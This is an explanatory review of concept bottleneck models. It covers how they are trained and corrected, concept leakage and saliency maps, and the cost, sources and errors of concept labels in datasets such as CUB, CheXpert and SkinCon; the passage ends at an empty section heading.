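# Expert concept labels in concept bottleneck models: their cost, their errors, and whether concept predictions use the right part of the input

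## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what must its annotators supply?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine learning model that first predicts a set of concepts that people have named in advance, such as "white throat" or "bone spur", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. A CBM that identifies birds turns a photograph into a list of values for throat colour, wing colour, beak shape and so on, and derives the species from the list. The list is the bottleneck because the photograph can affect the final step only through it.

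Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, cite systems from 2009 that used the same idea to recognise faces and animals but soon fell behind ordinary neural networks in accuracy. They contributed a simple way to convert an existing network, by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match a concept label. The literature has since grown quickly, and Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) survey more than 100 papers in *What's in the Bottle?*. According to the survey, CBM users can read an explanation in familiar terms, correct a wrong concept and see the answer change, and tell whether a wrong answer came from badly detected concepts or from faulty reasoning over correctly detected ones.

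### Training data and training methods

A CBM learns from triples (x, c, y), where x is the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and y is the task label, the recorded final answer. The vector c = (c₁, …, cₖ) holds a label for each of k concepts, usually 1 for present and 0 for absent. An ordinary classifier needs only x and y, so c is what annotators must add. They supply it only for training, because the trained model predicts the concepts itself.

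A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept predictor g maps the input to predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x), and the label predictor f maps those concepts to a predicted answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). The concept predictor is normally a large neural network. The label predictor is often a single linear layer, which lets a person see how much each concept contributed to the answer.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the pair. L is the task loss, which grows as the predicted answer gets further from the task label, and Lⱼ is the equivalent loss for concept j. The subscript i indexes training examples.

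- Independent training fits the two parts separately. The concept predictor minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ), and the label predictor minimises Σᵢ L(f(cᵢ), yᵢ), learning from the recorded concept labels.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then chooses f to minimise Σᵢ L(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ), so that f learns from predicted concepts, mistakes included.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising Σᵢ [L(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)].

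The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes errors in the concepts relative to errors in the final answer. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. Training with a very large λ is equivalent to sequential training.

Koh and colleagues tested CBMs on two datasets. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, which they paired with 112 yes-or-no concepts. The Osteoarthritis Initiative provided 36,369 knee X-ray observations with ten graded concepts, such as joint space narrowing, and an overall severity grade for the model to predict. On CUB, the jointly trained model misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, compared with roughly 24% for the other two methods and 17.5% for a comparable network trained without concepts. On the X-rays, the CBMs matched or slightly beat the ordinary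 network. All three CBMs got only about 3% of the bird concepts wrong. This is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because on average about nine in ten of CUB's concept labels are "absent", so a model that always predicted "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

### From photograph to species, and a correction

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a CBM small enough to follow by hand. It uses six concepts to distinguish two similar species, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. Its concept predictor gives each concept a value between −1 (absent) and +1 (present). Its label predictor multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results to get a score s. It then uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), to convert s to the probability that the bird is a Savannah sparrow.

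Suppose the photograph shows a Savannah sparrow and the concept predictor misses the stripes on its chest. The concepts below come from the real model, but the values and weights are invented for illustration.

| Concept | Predicted value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −0.4 | −1.0 | +0.40 |
| Warm-coloured chest | +0.3 | −1.5 | −0.45 |
| Plain sides | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
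| Crested head | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.10 |
| White throat | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.70 |
| Striped chest | −0.8 | +2.0 | −1.60 |

The contributions add up to −1.05, which the sigmoid turns into a 26% probability of Savannah, so the model predicts "Le Conte's". A person looking at the photograph sees the stripes and sets "striped chest" to +1. This raises the concept's contribution from −1.60 to +2.00 and the total score to 2.55. The probability of Savannah rises to 93%, and the prediction changes to "Savannah". Replacing a predicted concept value while the model is in use is called an intervention, and it requires no retraining.

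*Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which raising "brown wing" from 0.01 to 1.00 changes the prediction from Swainson Warbler to Great Crested Flycatcher. Koh and colleagues simulated corrections on a larger scale. On the knee X-rays, where severity is graded from 0 to 3, supplying the true values of just two concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

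Many CBMs pass f a raw score for each concept, called a logit, which becomes a probability only after going through a sigmoid. A logit has no natural value for "certainly present", so Koh and colleagues set it to the 95th percentile of its training values when the concept was present and to the 5th percentile when it was absent, a choice they call ad hoc.

The effect of interventions also depends on how the model was trained. The independently trained model did best when all ten knee concepts were corrected, as one would expect, since its label predictor had learned from recorded labels. A jointly trained model with a very small λ got slightly worse when given the true concepts, because its label predictor had learned to use the concept units for something other than the concepts they were named after.

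### Class-level and instance-level labels

Annotators can supply the concept labels c in two forms. Instance-level labels describe each example separately. Radiologists assessed each knee X-ray individually, for example, so two knees with the same severity grade can have different concept labels. Class-level labels are the same for every example of a class. Koh and colleagues made the CUB labels class-level by taking a majority vote within each species, and many later studies use their version.

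A class-level table for CUB has 22,400 entries (200 species × 112 concepts), while labeling every photograph separately would require about 1.3 million. However, class-level labels can describe features that a photograph doesn't show. Bogani and colleagues point out that a Savannah sparrow photographed from behind still carries the label "striped chest", and they had to select their test photographs by hand to avoid such cases.

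Class-level labels also make a good score less informative. When Bogani and colleagues gave their label predictor the recorded concept labels instead of predicted ones, it classified all 59 test photographs correctly. But those labels already identify the species, because every Savannah sparrow in the dataset has the same six values and every Le Conte's sparrow has another six. Simulated interventions on CUB have a similar problem, since correcting a concept also gives the model information about the species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their CUB results are optimistic because they assume that birds of one species always share the same concept values.

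### Concept embedding models and leakage

A CBM gives its label predictor only one number per concept, and it loses accuracy if the chosen concepts leave out something the task needs. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) replaces that number with a vector. Its concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", along with a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector). To intervene, a person sets p to 1 or 0, which leaves only the appropriate vector. A CEM needs the same concept labels as an ordinary CBM, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that its vectors capture meaning beyond those labels.

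Concept leakage occurs when a predicted concept value contains information beyond the concept itself, usually about the task label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines the main form, task leakage, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), meaning the predicted concept Ĉᵢ carries more information about the task label Y than the true concept Cᵢ does. Predicted values can also leak information about other concepts.

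Leakage can occur without vectors or joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a concept predictor on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image. They then trained a label predictor to decide from the two probabilities whether a digit was odd or even. The model reached 69% accuracy, while the true concept labels would have allowed only 50%. The probability of "is a 4" depends on how close an image lies to the network's boundary for 4s, and that distance carries information about which other digit the image shows.

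*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking case on PartImageNet, a dataset with 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier given the true yes-or-no concept labels reached only about 12% task accuracy, while a standard CBM reached 71%, with 99% concept accuracy. The concepts alone cannot account for the CBM's task accuracy, so most of it must come from other information in the predicted concept values.

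One remedy for leakage is to round each concept prediction to 0 or 1 before f receives it. Models that do this are called hard CBMs, and those that pass on probabilities or logits are called soft CBMs. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats hard CBMs as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the data. In tests by Alshami and colleagues, hard CBMs showed almost no leakage, but their accuracy on PartImageNet fell to 9 or 10%.

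### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture showing how much each pixel contributed to a given output. Four of the methods for computing one come up repeatedly in work on CBMs.

Plain gradients measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly, which takes a single backward pass through the network. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank reference image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel's value. The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and divides it backwards through the network, splitting each unit's share among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed. Grad-CAM takes the coarse grid of features in a late layer of an image network, weights each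 feature by its average gradient, adds the features up and keeps the positive part. This gives a blurry heat map of regions instead of a separate score for each pixel.

These estimates can disagree, so a claim about which part of an image a model uses needs to specify the method. Alshami and colleagues measured the share of a concept's positive score that fell inside the region marked for that concept. For the same standard CBM on CUB, the share was 28% with Grad-CAM and 65% with Guided Grad-CAM, a variant that sharpens the map with pixel-level gradients.

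A saliency map also has to be defined for a particular output. A concept saliency map shows which pixels produced one concept prediction, such as the value for "striped chest". A map from the answer to the concepts shows which concepts produced "Savannah". With a linear label predictor, this second map requires no special method, because the last column of the table above already provides it. It can be perfectly accurate even when the concept saliency map shows that "striped chest" came from the grass behind the bird. People who praise CBMs as transparent usually mean the step from concepts to answer. The step from pixels to concepts is an ordinary neural network and is as opaque as any other.

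### The two claims

Hu and colleagues describe two common criticisms of CBMs. One is that training depends heavily on concept labels that are "typically provided by experts, which can be costly". The other is that concept saliency maps frequently fail to match input saliency maps, "causing concept predictions to correspond to irrelevant input features". They say this mismatch is often due to inaccurate concept labels or an unclear relationship between concepts and input features. They use both criticisms to motivate a training method that needs labels for only a small share of the data.

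In the second claim, "input saliency map" may mean a map for the model's final answer. If so, a mismatch is not by itself a fault, because the map for "white throat" should highlight the throat even when the species prediction depends mainly on the chest. Hu and colleagues infer from the mismatch that a concept prediction depends on parts of the input unrelated to the concept, and this inference can be tested.

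Both claims matter to anyone who relies on the explanations. For example, a radiologist might read that a model predicted severe arthritis because it found a bone spur. The training labels determined when the model reports a bone spur. If good labels were too expensive and the developers used fewer or rougher ones, "bone spur" may not mean what she thinks it means. And if the model infers the spur from another part of the X-ray that correlates with spurs in the training data, the explanation is false even when the spur is there. She would have no reason to correct it, and the prediction could fail at another hospital where the correlation doesn't hold. High concept accuracy doesn't rule out either problem, because it only measures how often the predicted value matches the label.

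People do act on concept predictions. In the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues, participants who could change concept values did so for 33% of wrongly detected concepts and only 5% of correctly detected ones. They classified 88% of birds correctly when they intervened and 79% when they did not, although a little over a third of them never changed a concept. They could check whether a value was right, but not which part of the photograph the model had used to predict it. The interface showed the photograph and six boxes, blue for detected and grey for not detected, so the box for a stripe would have looked the same whether the model found the stripe on the chest or inferred it from the background.

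## Who labels the concepts, and what does it cost?

The first criticism that Hu and colleagues describe is that experts usually supply the concept labels and that the labels are expensive. The documentation of the main datasets only partly supports the first claim. Crowd workers labeled the birds in CUB, biomedical students labeled a set of blood cells, and a computer program labeled almost all of a large set of chest X-rays. Specialists did label the knee X-rays and a set of skin photographs. The expense is harder to check because the datasets' creators rarely published how long the labeling took or what they paid for it.

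### Crowd workers and the bird labels

Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, built CUB from Flickr photographs, which they had screened and labeled through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The species list came from an online field guide, and the 312 yes-or-no attributes came from an online tool for identifying birds. The labeling form grouped the attributes into 28 questions, such as belly colour with its 15 options. Ordinary workers therefore answered questions that drew on knowledge of birds. Koh and colleagues state that the person behind each annotation was "not a birding expert".

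Wah, Branson and colleagues report in *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop* that one worker answered the attribute questions for each photograph. Workers could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", or report that the relevant part of the bird was not visible. Five workers per photograph clicked on the location of each of 15 body parts. An attribute question took 7.64 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5.38 seconds, and a click on a part took about 3 seconds. A copy of the dataset's README file on GitHub lists a time in seconds for every attribute label. The technical report gives no rate of pay.

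The workers recorded about 3.7 million values for the 312 attributes. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112.

### Who labeled the medical images

The Osteoarthritis Initiative follows people who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. Its radiologists had already graded the X-rays for the study, so CBM developers did not have to commission concept labels. Two radiologists graded overall severity and joint space narrowing, and a third settled some of their disagreements. A single radiologist graded the other features, including eight of the ten concepts that Koh and colleagues used, which cover bone spurs and hardened bone at various places in the knee.

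Even here, experts produced only some of the labels. The radiologists assessed those eight features only in participants who had at some point reached the standard threshold for arthritis in at least one knee. The researchers who prepared the data entered zero for everyone else, assuming that a knee without arthritis has none of the features. Koh and colleagues describe these procedures in some detail but report no reading times or fees.

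The chest X-rays had a different history. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, collected 224,316 images of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital, along with the reports that radiologists had written about them. A rule-based program then turned the reports into labels for 14 observations, such as fluid around the lungs or a fracture. It worked in three steps:

- It searched the summary section of each report for mentions of an observation, using a long list of phrases that radiologists had compiled.
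- It classified each mention as positive, negative or uncertain by applying rules to the grammar of the sentence. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax", for example, counts as uncertain.
- It combined the mentions into one label per observation. A single positive mention was enough for a positive label, and an observation that the report never mentioned was left blank.

Radiologists read the images again only for evaluation. Three read each of the 200 examinations in the validation set and five read each of the 500 in the test set, for a total of 3,100 readings, compared with 187,641 examinations in the training set. The training labels also rely on expert judgement, but the hospital had already paid for it as part of ordinary care.

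*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is the closest example of an expert labeling images one by one for a concept-based model. Two dermatologists listed 48 terms that their profession uses to describe skin, such as "plaque", "scale" and "ulcer". One dermatologist with six years of experience then labeled 3,230 images from one collection and 656 from another. A second checked 323 of them, and two more independently labeled a sample of 956. Daneshjou and colleagues call this kind of labeling laborious but don't report how many hours it took or what the dermatologists were paid.

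They also describe the seven-point set (derm7pt), an older and narrower skin dataset with 1,011 images and seven criteria associated with melanoma. They do not say who labeled it or what the labeling cost. In their view, medical datasets tend to cover a single diagnosis because the annotations require specialist knowledge.

The best direct evidence that specialists are too expensive comes from *WBCAtt* (Tsutsui, Pang and Wen, 2023), a dataset of 10,298 microscope images of white blood cells labeled with 11 attributes, such as the shape of the nucleus and the colour of the granules. Pathologists helped define the attributes, but biomedical students did the labeling. The paper cites "cost limitations" as the reason for not hiring pathologists, but gives no cost figures for either group.

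The students had to be trained and their labels checked. Candidates first had to describe the five types of white blood cell, attend an information session and label a pilot set drawn from the same 100 images. Those who did well labeled 200 images and received feedback before starting the rest. Research scientists then reviewed every image, and pathologists helped settle the ambiguous cases. The students could see each cell's type, which pathologists had verified earlier. This made labeling easier, but it meant that the task label could influence the concept labels. *WBCAtt+* (2026) has since added about 10,000 pixel-level maps of five cell components.

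### How the bill grows

If every concept needs its own label in every image, the number of labels is the number of images times the number of concepts.

| Dataset | Images | Concepts | Images × concepts | Source of the training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 | 112 | 1,320,256 | One crowd worker per image |
| Osteoarthritis Initiative | 36,369 | 10 | 363,690 | One or two radiologists per concept, with some zeros filled in |
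| CheXpert | 224,316 | 14 | 3,140,424 | Software reading radiologists' reports |
| SkinCon | 3,886 | 48 | 186,528 | One dermatologist |
| Seven-point set | 1,011 | 7 | 7,077 | Not given by Daneshjou and colleagues |
| WBCAtt | 10,298 | 11 | 113,278 | Students, with review by scientists |

Most of the sets labeled by specialists are small, and the largest relies on software. For everyday objects too, the number of possible labels is the number of objects multiplied by the number of attributes. *COCO Attributes*, which used crowd workers to label things like cars and sandwiches, had about 200 attributes and 180,000 objects, or 36 million possible labels.

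However, people don't always answer one question per label. CUB's form obtained 312 values from 28 questions. SkinCon's dermatologist only had to mark the terms that applied, and in the sample of 323 images that a colleague checked there were 1,082 marks, or about three per image. A more realistic formula for the labour cost is

cost = N × q × r × t × w / 3600,

where N is the number of images, q the number of questions per image, r the number of people who answer each question, t the seconds per answer and w the hourly pay.

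The table below applies this formula to CUB, using the measured average of 7.64 seconds and one person per question. It is based on the assumptions that a crowd worker earns $15 an hour and that a specialist earns $150 an hour and works at the same speed.

| What the annotator fills in | Answers | Hours | Crowd worker | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept for each photograph (11,788 × 112) | 1,320,256 | 2,802 | $42,000 | $420,000 |
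| Each grouped question for each photograph (11,788 × 28) | 330,064 | 700 | $10,500 | $105,000 |
| Each concept for each species (200 × 112) | 22,400 | 48 | $710 | $7,100 |
| Each grouped question for each species (200 × 28) | 5,600 | 12 | $180 | $1,800 |

The second row is probably closest to what CUB's workers did, though it is not entirely clear whether the 7.64 seconds covers a grouped question or a single yes-or-no attribute. The species rows show what a knowledgeable person could save by filling in a class-level table directly. Koh and colleagues saved nothing this way, because they computed their class-level labels from answers workers had already given for every photograph.

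So the price of labels for the same 200 species can vary more than 200-fold with the form of the labels alone, and the choice of annotator adds another factor of ten. These sums exclude recruitment, training, platform fees, checking and the marking of part locations. At about 3 seconds per click, having five workers each mark 15 parts in every photograph would take roughly 740 hours in total, slightly more than the 700 hours for the grouped attribute questions.

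Medical images take longer to read than 7.64 seconds, but a specialist can judge several concepts in one look. If SkinCon's dermatologist spent a minute on each image, the whole set took about 65 hours, which would cost $9,700 at the same assumed rate, a modest sum for a research project. If a radiologist spent a minute on each examination in CheXpert's training set, the work would take about 3,100 hours and cost $470,000, or $1.4 million with three readers. That scale is probably one reason Irvin and colleagues wrote software to do the labeling.

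It is therefore fair to describe specialists' instance-level labels on a large dataset as costly, but not the labels in CUB. Labeling only some of the images would lower N. Using a vision-language model to judge whether a described concept appears in an image would replace the hourly wage with the price of computing.

### What the labels buy

Concept labels can also save money, because a model trained with them may need fewer examples. Koh and colleagues tested this by retraining their models on random subsets of the data. On the knee X-rays, a sequentially trained CBM using about 25% of the data performed about as well as an ordinary network using all of it.

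Suppose an X-ray with its severity grade costs a, and adding the ten concept labels costs b. The data for an ordinary network trained on n X-rays then costs n × a, while the data for a CBM trained on a quarter as many costs (n/4) × (a + b). The CBM's data is cheaper if b is less than 3a, which may often be true in medicine. Koh and colleagues point out that a new training example can require an expensive or invasive procedure, while a doctor who is already looking at an image can add a few annotations for relatively little.

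Concept labels did not reduce the need for training images as much on the bird task. With few training photographs, the jointly trained CBM was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. A plausible reason for the difference is that radiologists use the ten knee concepts directly when they grade severity, so those labels contain much of the information needed to predict the grade.

Koh and colleagues also derived a formula for when concept labels should help, in the simple case where both parts of the model are linear regressions. Let d be the number of input features and k the number of concepts, and let σ_C² and σ_Y² be the variances of the noise in the concept labels and the task labels. As the number of training examples grows, the excess error of an independently trained CBM (its error beyond the unavoidable minimum), divided by that of an ordinary regression, is at most

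((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input features and concept labels that have a tenth as much noise as the task labels, the ratio is 0.10. Excess error in linear regression is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the CBM would need about a tenth as many. If the concept labels are as noisy as the task labels, the ratio rises to about 0.5, so cheap labels can undo part of the saving if they are noisier. Real CBMs use deep networks, so the formula indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

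### The price of an answer while the model is in use

Training labels are a one-time expense, but interventions add a recurring one because someone must supply a concept value each time. In 2011, before CBMs existed in their current form, Wah and colleagues built a bird identification system that could ask its user to click on a body part or answer a question about an attribute. It chose the question with the highest ratio of expected information to expected answering time. Since an attribute question takes about two and a half times as long to answer as a click, the system preferred it only when it expected at least about two and a half times as much information. In simulations with stored answers from crowd workers, the system took 58 seconds on average to identify a bird with this rule, compared with 94 seconds with a rule that ignored time.

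Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, brought the idea to CBMs. Their method, CooP, gives each concept that it has not yet asked about a score:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept prediction, which is highest when the model gives "present" and "absent" equal probability. Influence is how much the probability of the current answer is expected to change once the concept's value is known. The method scales each quantity to between 0 and 1, and the researchers tune the weights α, β and γ on validation data. CooP selects the concept with the highest score, obtains its value, updates the prediction, and repeats until the budget runs out.

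For example, with all three weights set to 1, a concept with uncertainty 0.9, influence 0.6 and cost 1.0 scores 0.5. Another with uncertainty 0.6, influence 0.4 and cost 0.1 scores 0.9, so the method selects the second concept, although its label would be less informative.

Chauhan and colleagues tried three ways of setting the costs. Unit costs are the same for every query, which they considered reasonable for CUB because most people can see the colour of a wing. They also used random costs between 1 and 7 as a stress test on CUB and the knee X-rays. For CheXpert, they consulted domain experts and set a cost of 1 for the concepts that are easiest to judge, 3 for harder ones and 10 for the hardest. For instance, a non-expert can recognise a pacemaker or another support device, while an enlarged heart calls for a nurse or physician and some other findings need a radiologist. These costs are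 all relative, so they can be used to compare queries but not to work out how much money or time a query takes.

Taking costs into account gave better predictions than ignoring them for the same total spending, and both approaches beat asking about concepts in a fixed order. The size of the benefit is less certain. For five queries at equal cost, the paper's abstract reports gains of 5 to 10% over competitive baselines, while its results section reports 20 to 25% over any fixed order.

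The experiments also made answers easier to get than they would be in practice, because recorded labels stood in for a person's answers. For one bird photograph, CooP selected questions about the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. These questions are sensible when the model cannot detect the features, but a person looking at the photograph could not see them either. The simulation could answer because CUB's class-level labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph. The cost model also assumes that each concept costs the same regardless of earlier answers, whereas a radiologist who has just examined an X-ray for one finding can probably check the next one more quickly.

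## How do errors get into concept labels?

Annotators make some of the errors in concept labels, and researchers introduce others when they prepare the labels for training. A concept label counts as an error, or annotation noise, if it does not match what the example shows. So "striped tail" is wrong for a photograph in which a branch hides the tail, even if every bird of that species has a striped tail.

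### Mistakes and disagreements

Wah and colleagues warned in their technical report on CUB that attributes and part locations are more prone to error and subjective judgement than species labels. With one worker per photograph, there is no second answer to compare with the first. The dataset also doesn't record who the worker was, so it is hard to find careless workers and discard their answers.

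Some mistakes are obvious. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) includes a photograph of a bird's head for which the worker also marked features of the body and tail. Other errors come from the vocabulary. Koh and colleagues mention that some workers call a belly red while others call it rufous, a reddish brown. A worker who picks the wrong colour creates two errors, a false "present" for that colour and a false "absent" for the correct one.

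In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also suggest fatigue and subjective labeling as likely causes, but they measure neither. They cite a finding that 12% of the animal images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, have the wrong class label, and expect concept labels to be worse. This is plausible because each example has many concept labels. If an annotator gets each label right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, only about a third of the CUB photographs will have all 112 concepts labeled correctly.

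Experts also disagree, but the finished dataset may not show it. Koh and colleagues describe a knee X-ray dataset in which two radiologists graded severity from 0 to 4. A third graded the X-ray only if the first two disagreed about whether the grade was below 2, or about whether the knee had got better or worse over time. If the third grade matched neither of the others, the three met to agree on one. For other disagreements, such as a 2 against a 3, the more senior radiologist's grade went into the dataset. Eight of the ten concepts had a single reader, so there was no disagreement to record. Koh and colleagues do not report how often the readers differed on the other two.

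### Features that the picture does not show

A careful annotator can still produce a bad label if the dataset has no good way to record that a feature is hidden. CUB let workers report that a part was not visible. Koh and colleagues ignored this information in training but used it when they simulated interventions, setting every hidden concept to 0. A hidden striped tail could therefore be labeled "present" in training and "absent" in the interventions.

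The problem is worse when the labels describe a class from the outset. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), another common test set for CBMs, has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and one list of 85 attributes for each kind. The attributes include "fierce" and "solitary", but a photograph of one animal standing alone doesn't show whether its species is solitary. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps both attributes even in a version of the dataset reduced to nine concepts.

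Training can also hide a feature that the annotator could see. Developers usually crop each training image at random so that the network learns to cope with variation, but they leave the concept labels unchanged. One crop of a photograph may include the tail and the next may cut it off, yet the network has to predict "striped tail" for both. Penaloza and colleagues argue that this makes some mislabeling inevitable even with perfect annotators, but they do not estimate how often it happens. Koh and colleagues also varied the colours of their training images at random, which could similarly cause mislabeling by making similar colour concepts harder to tell apart.

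### From 312 attributes to 112 concepts

Koh and colleagues considered the workers' labels too noisy to use directly and cleaned them in four steps:

1. They started with the 312 yes-or-no attributes recorded for each photograph.
2. For each species and attribute, they counted the photographs marked "present".
3. If these made up more than half of the species' photographs, they set the attribute to "present" for all of them. Otherwise they set it to "absent" for all of them.
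4. They deleted every attribute that was now present in fewer than ten species, which left 112.

Suppose CUB has 30 photographs of a species and workers marked "white belly" on 18 of them (60%). All 30 photographs then get that label, including the 12 where workers did not mark it. Whether this helps depends on why workers did not mark it on those 12. The breakdown below is invented.

| Photographs | Worker's label | What the photograph shows | Label after the vote | Effect |
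|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Present | White belly | Present | Correct before and after |
| 1 | Present | Hidden belly, worker guessed | Present | Error remains |
| 5 | Absent | White belly, worker chose "buff" | Present | Error removed |
| 4 | Absent | Hidden belly | Present | Error created |
| 3 | Absent | Brown belly of a female or juvenile | Present | Error created |

The vote removes five errors and creates seven. With more careless workers and fewer hidden bellies, it would have come out ahead.

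Voting works very well against independent mistakes. If each worker has a 20% chance of mislabelling a white belly, a vote over 30 photographs has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being wrong. But voting does not prevent errors that arise because the photographs differ, and it can fail when workers split their answers among similar terms. If 40% of them call a belly red, 35% rufous and 25% brown, no colour passes 50% and the species is given no belly colour.

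Koh and colleagues assume that birds of the same species share the same concept labels. They acknowledge exceptions when parts are hidden or when sexes and ages differ, but consider the assumption mostly true for CUB. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) agrees that voting improves performance overall, but warns that it can make models less fair in some cases. Birds that look unlike most of their species are clearly the ones disadvantaged.

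Saralajew and colleagues compared the resulting class-level labels with the workers' original labels and found that the two matched on about 82% of image-concept pairs. That leaves roughly 20 mismatches among the 112 concepts for an average photograph. Some of the agreement is expected by chance, because most CUB labels are "absent". When they kept only the labels that workers had marked "definitely", about 55% of the total, agreement rose to just 84%. They conclude that the main problem is a structural mismatch between the two kinds of label, not a lack of confidence among the workers. That seems right, but workers can also be confident and wrong, so the 18% doesn't directly measure the errors that voting introduced.

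Both versions of the labels have flaws. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the workers' own labels identified the species only 37.5% of the time. The class-level labels reveal the species, so training can reward a model for inferring concepts from the species instead of detecting them in the image.

### Reports, blanks and "uncertain"

The program that labeled CheXpert's chest X-rays can misread a sentence in a radiologist's report. It also searches only the report's summary section, so it misses a fracture described only in another section.

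The program labels each finding positive, negative, uncertain or blank, but most CBMs need binary labels. A common conversion, called U-ones, turns "uncertain" into 1 and a blank into 0. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) used it to train the chest X-ray models in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*. Under this rule, a report that "cannot exclude" a collapsed lung gets the same label as one that describes a large collapse, and any finding the radiologist did not mention is labelled absent.

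Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, point out that CheXpert's "uncertain" label combines a radiologist's doubt about the image with the program's difficulty with the text. They put the share of uncertain labels at about 5%. If that applies to all 3.1 million combinations of image and observation, the rule for handling "uncertain" determines about 157,000 labels. In their experiments, the value assigned to "uncertain" in the training data made little difference, partly because such labels are rare. It mattered more during interventions, where any value above 0 helped the model distinguish doubt from a clear negative.

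Filling in missing concept labels can introduce errors. In the knee X-ray data, features that radiologists had not graded were entered as zeros, so the concepts could no longer separate most knees of severity grade 0 from those of grade 1. Koh and colleagues had to merge the two grades, which changed the task.

### Asking annotators how sure they are

Collins and colleagues tried to record doubt instead of removing it. CUB's confidence ratings are hard to use because nobody knows what probability a worker meant by "probably" or which options the doubt applied to. A worker describing a beak might be torn between "dagger" and "pointed" but certain that it is not rounded. When Collins and colleagues used these answers for interventions, both the probability they assigned to "probably" and the way they spread it over the options could change the results considerably.

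They therefore collected a new set of labels, CUB-S. They recruited 89 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and paid them $9 an hour plus a bonus that brought it up to $10. Each person described two birds using all 28 of CUB's attribute groups, which gave 4,984 answers. For each group, participants selected the options they thought plausible and dragged a bar to set a probability for each one. The result is a soft label, such as 70% "dagger" and 30% "pointed", instead of a yes or no. About half of the photographs had been misclassified by several CBMs and CEMs, so CUB-S probably contains more uncertainty than a random sample would.

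Participants most often chose 0 or 100 on the scale, with another peak at 50, where the bar started. They tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. Collins and colleagues suspect that participants saved effort by selecting only a few options and rounding high probabilities up to certainty. Most people's probabilities added up to about 100 for each group, but some went well over, partly because a bird can have several colours. Eye colour caused little trouble, but answers about size and upper-body colour varied more.

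Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities roughly matched how often they were right, but a few were very poorly calibrated. The calibration scores look somewhat better than they should because they include many probabilities that were easy to set to zero, such as the probability that a bird is purple. Collins and colleagues also compared the answers with the average CUB labels for the species, so a participant who accurately described an unusual bird would have lost points. But they found real mistakes too when they checked answers by hand.

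CUB-S also gives a reason to doubt the last step of the usual cleaning procedure, which deletes attributes present in too few species. Participants assigned substantial probability to attributes that Koh and colleagues had deleted in this step. Deleting rare attributes made practical sense because they are hard to learn, but people evidently see them in the photographs. If a bird's true belly colour was deleted, the bird is labelled as having none of the remaining belly colours.

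Interventions with these labels worked much worse than in the standard simulations, where the person is always certain and correct. Collins and colleagues tested CEMs with a selection method that had access to the true species and the participant's answers, and that picked the most helpful concept at each step. Even then, some answers turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Training on uncertain labels reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In their tests with the original CUB answers, averages over a whole species worked much better than one worker's answers. But the averages also carry information about the species, so this result does not show that they describe the photograph better.

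### How experiments imitate these errors

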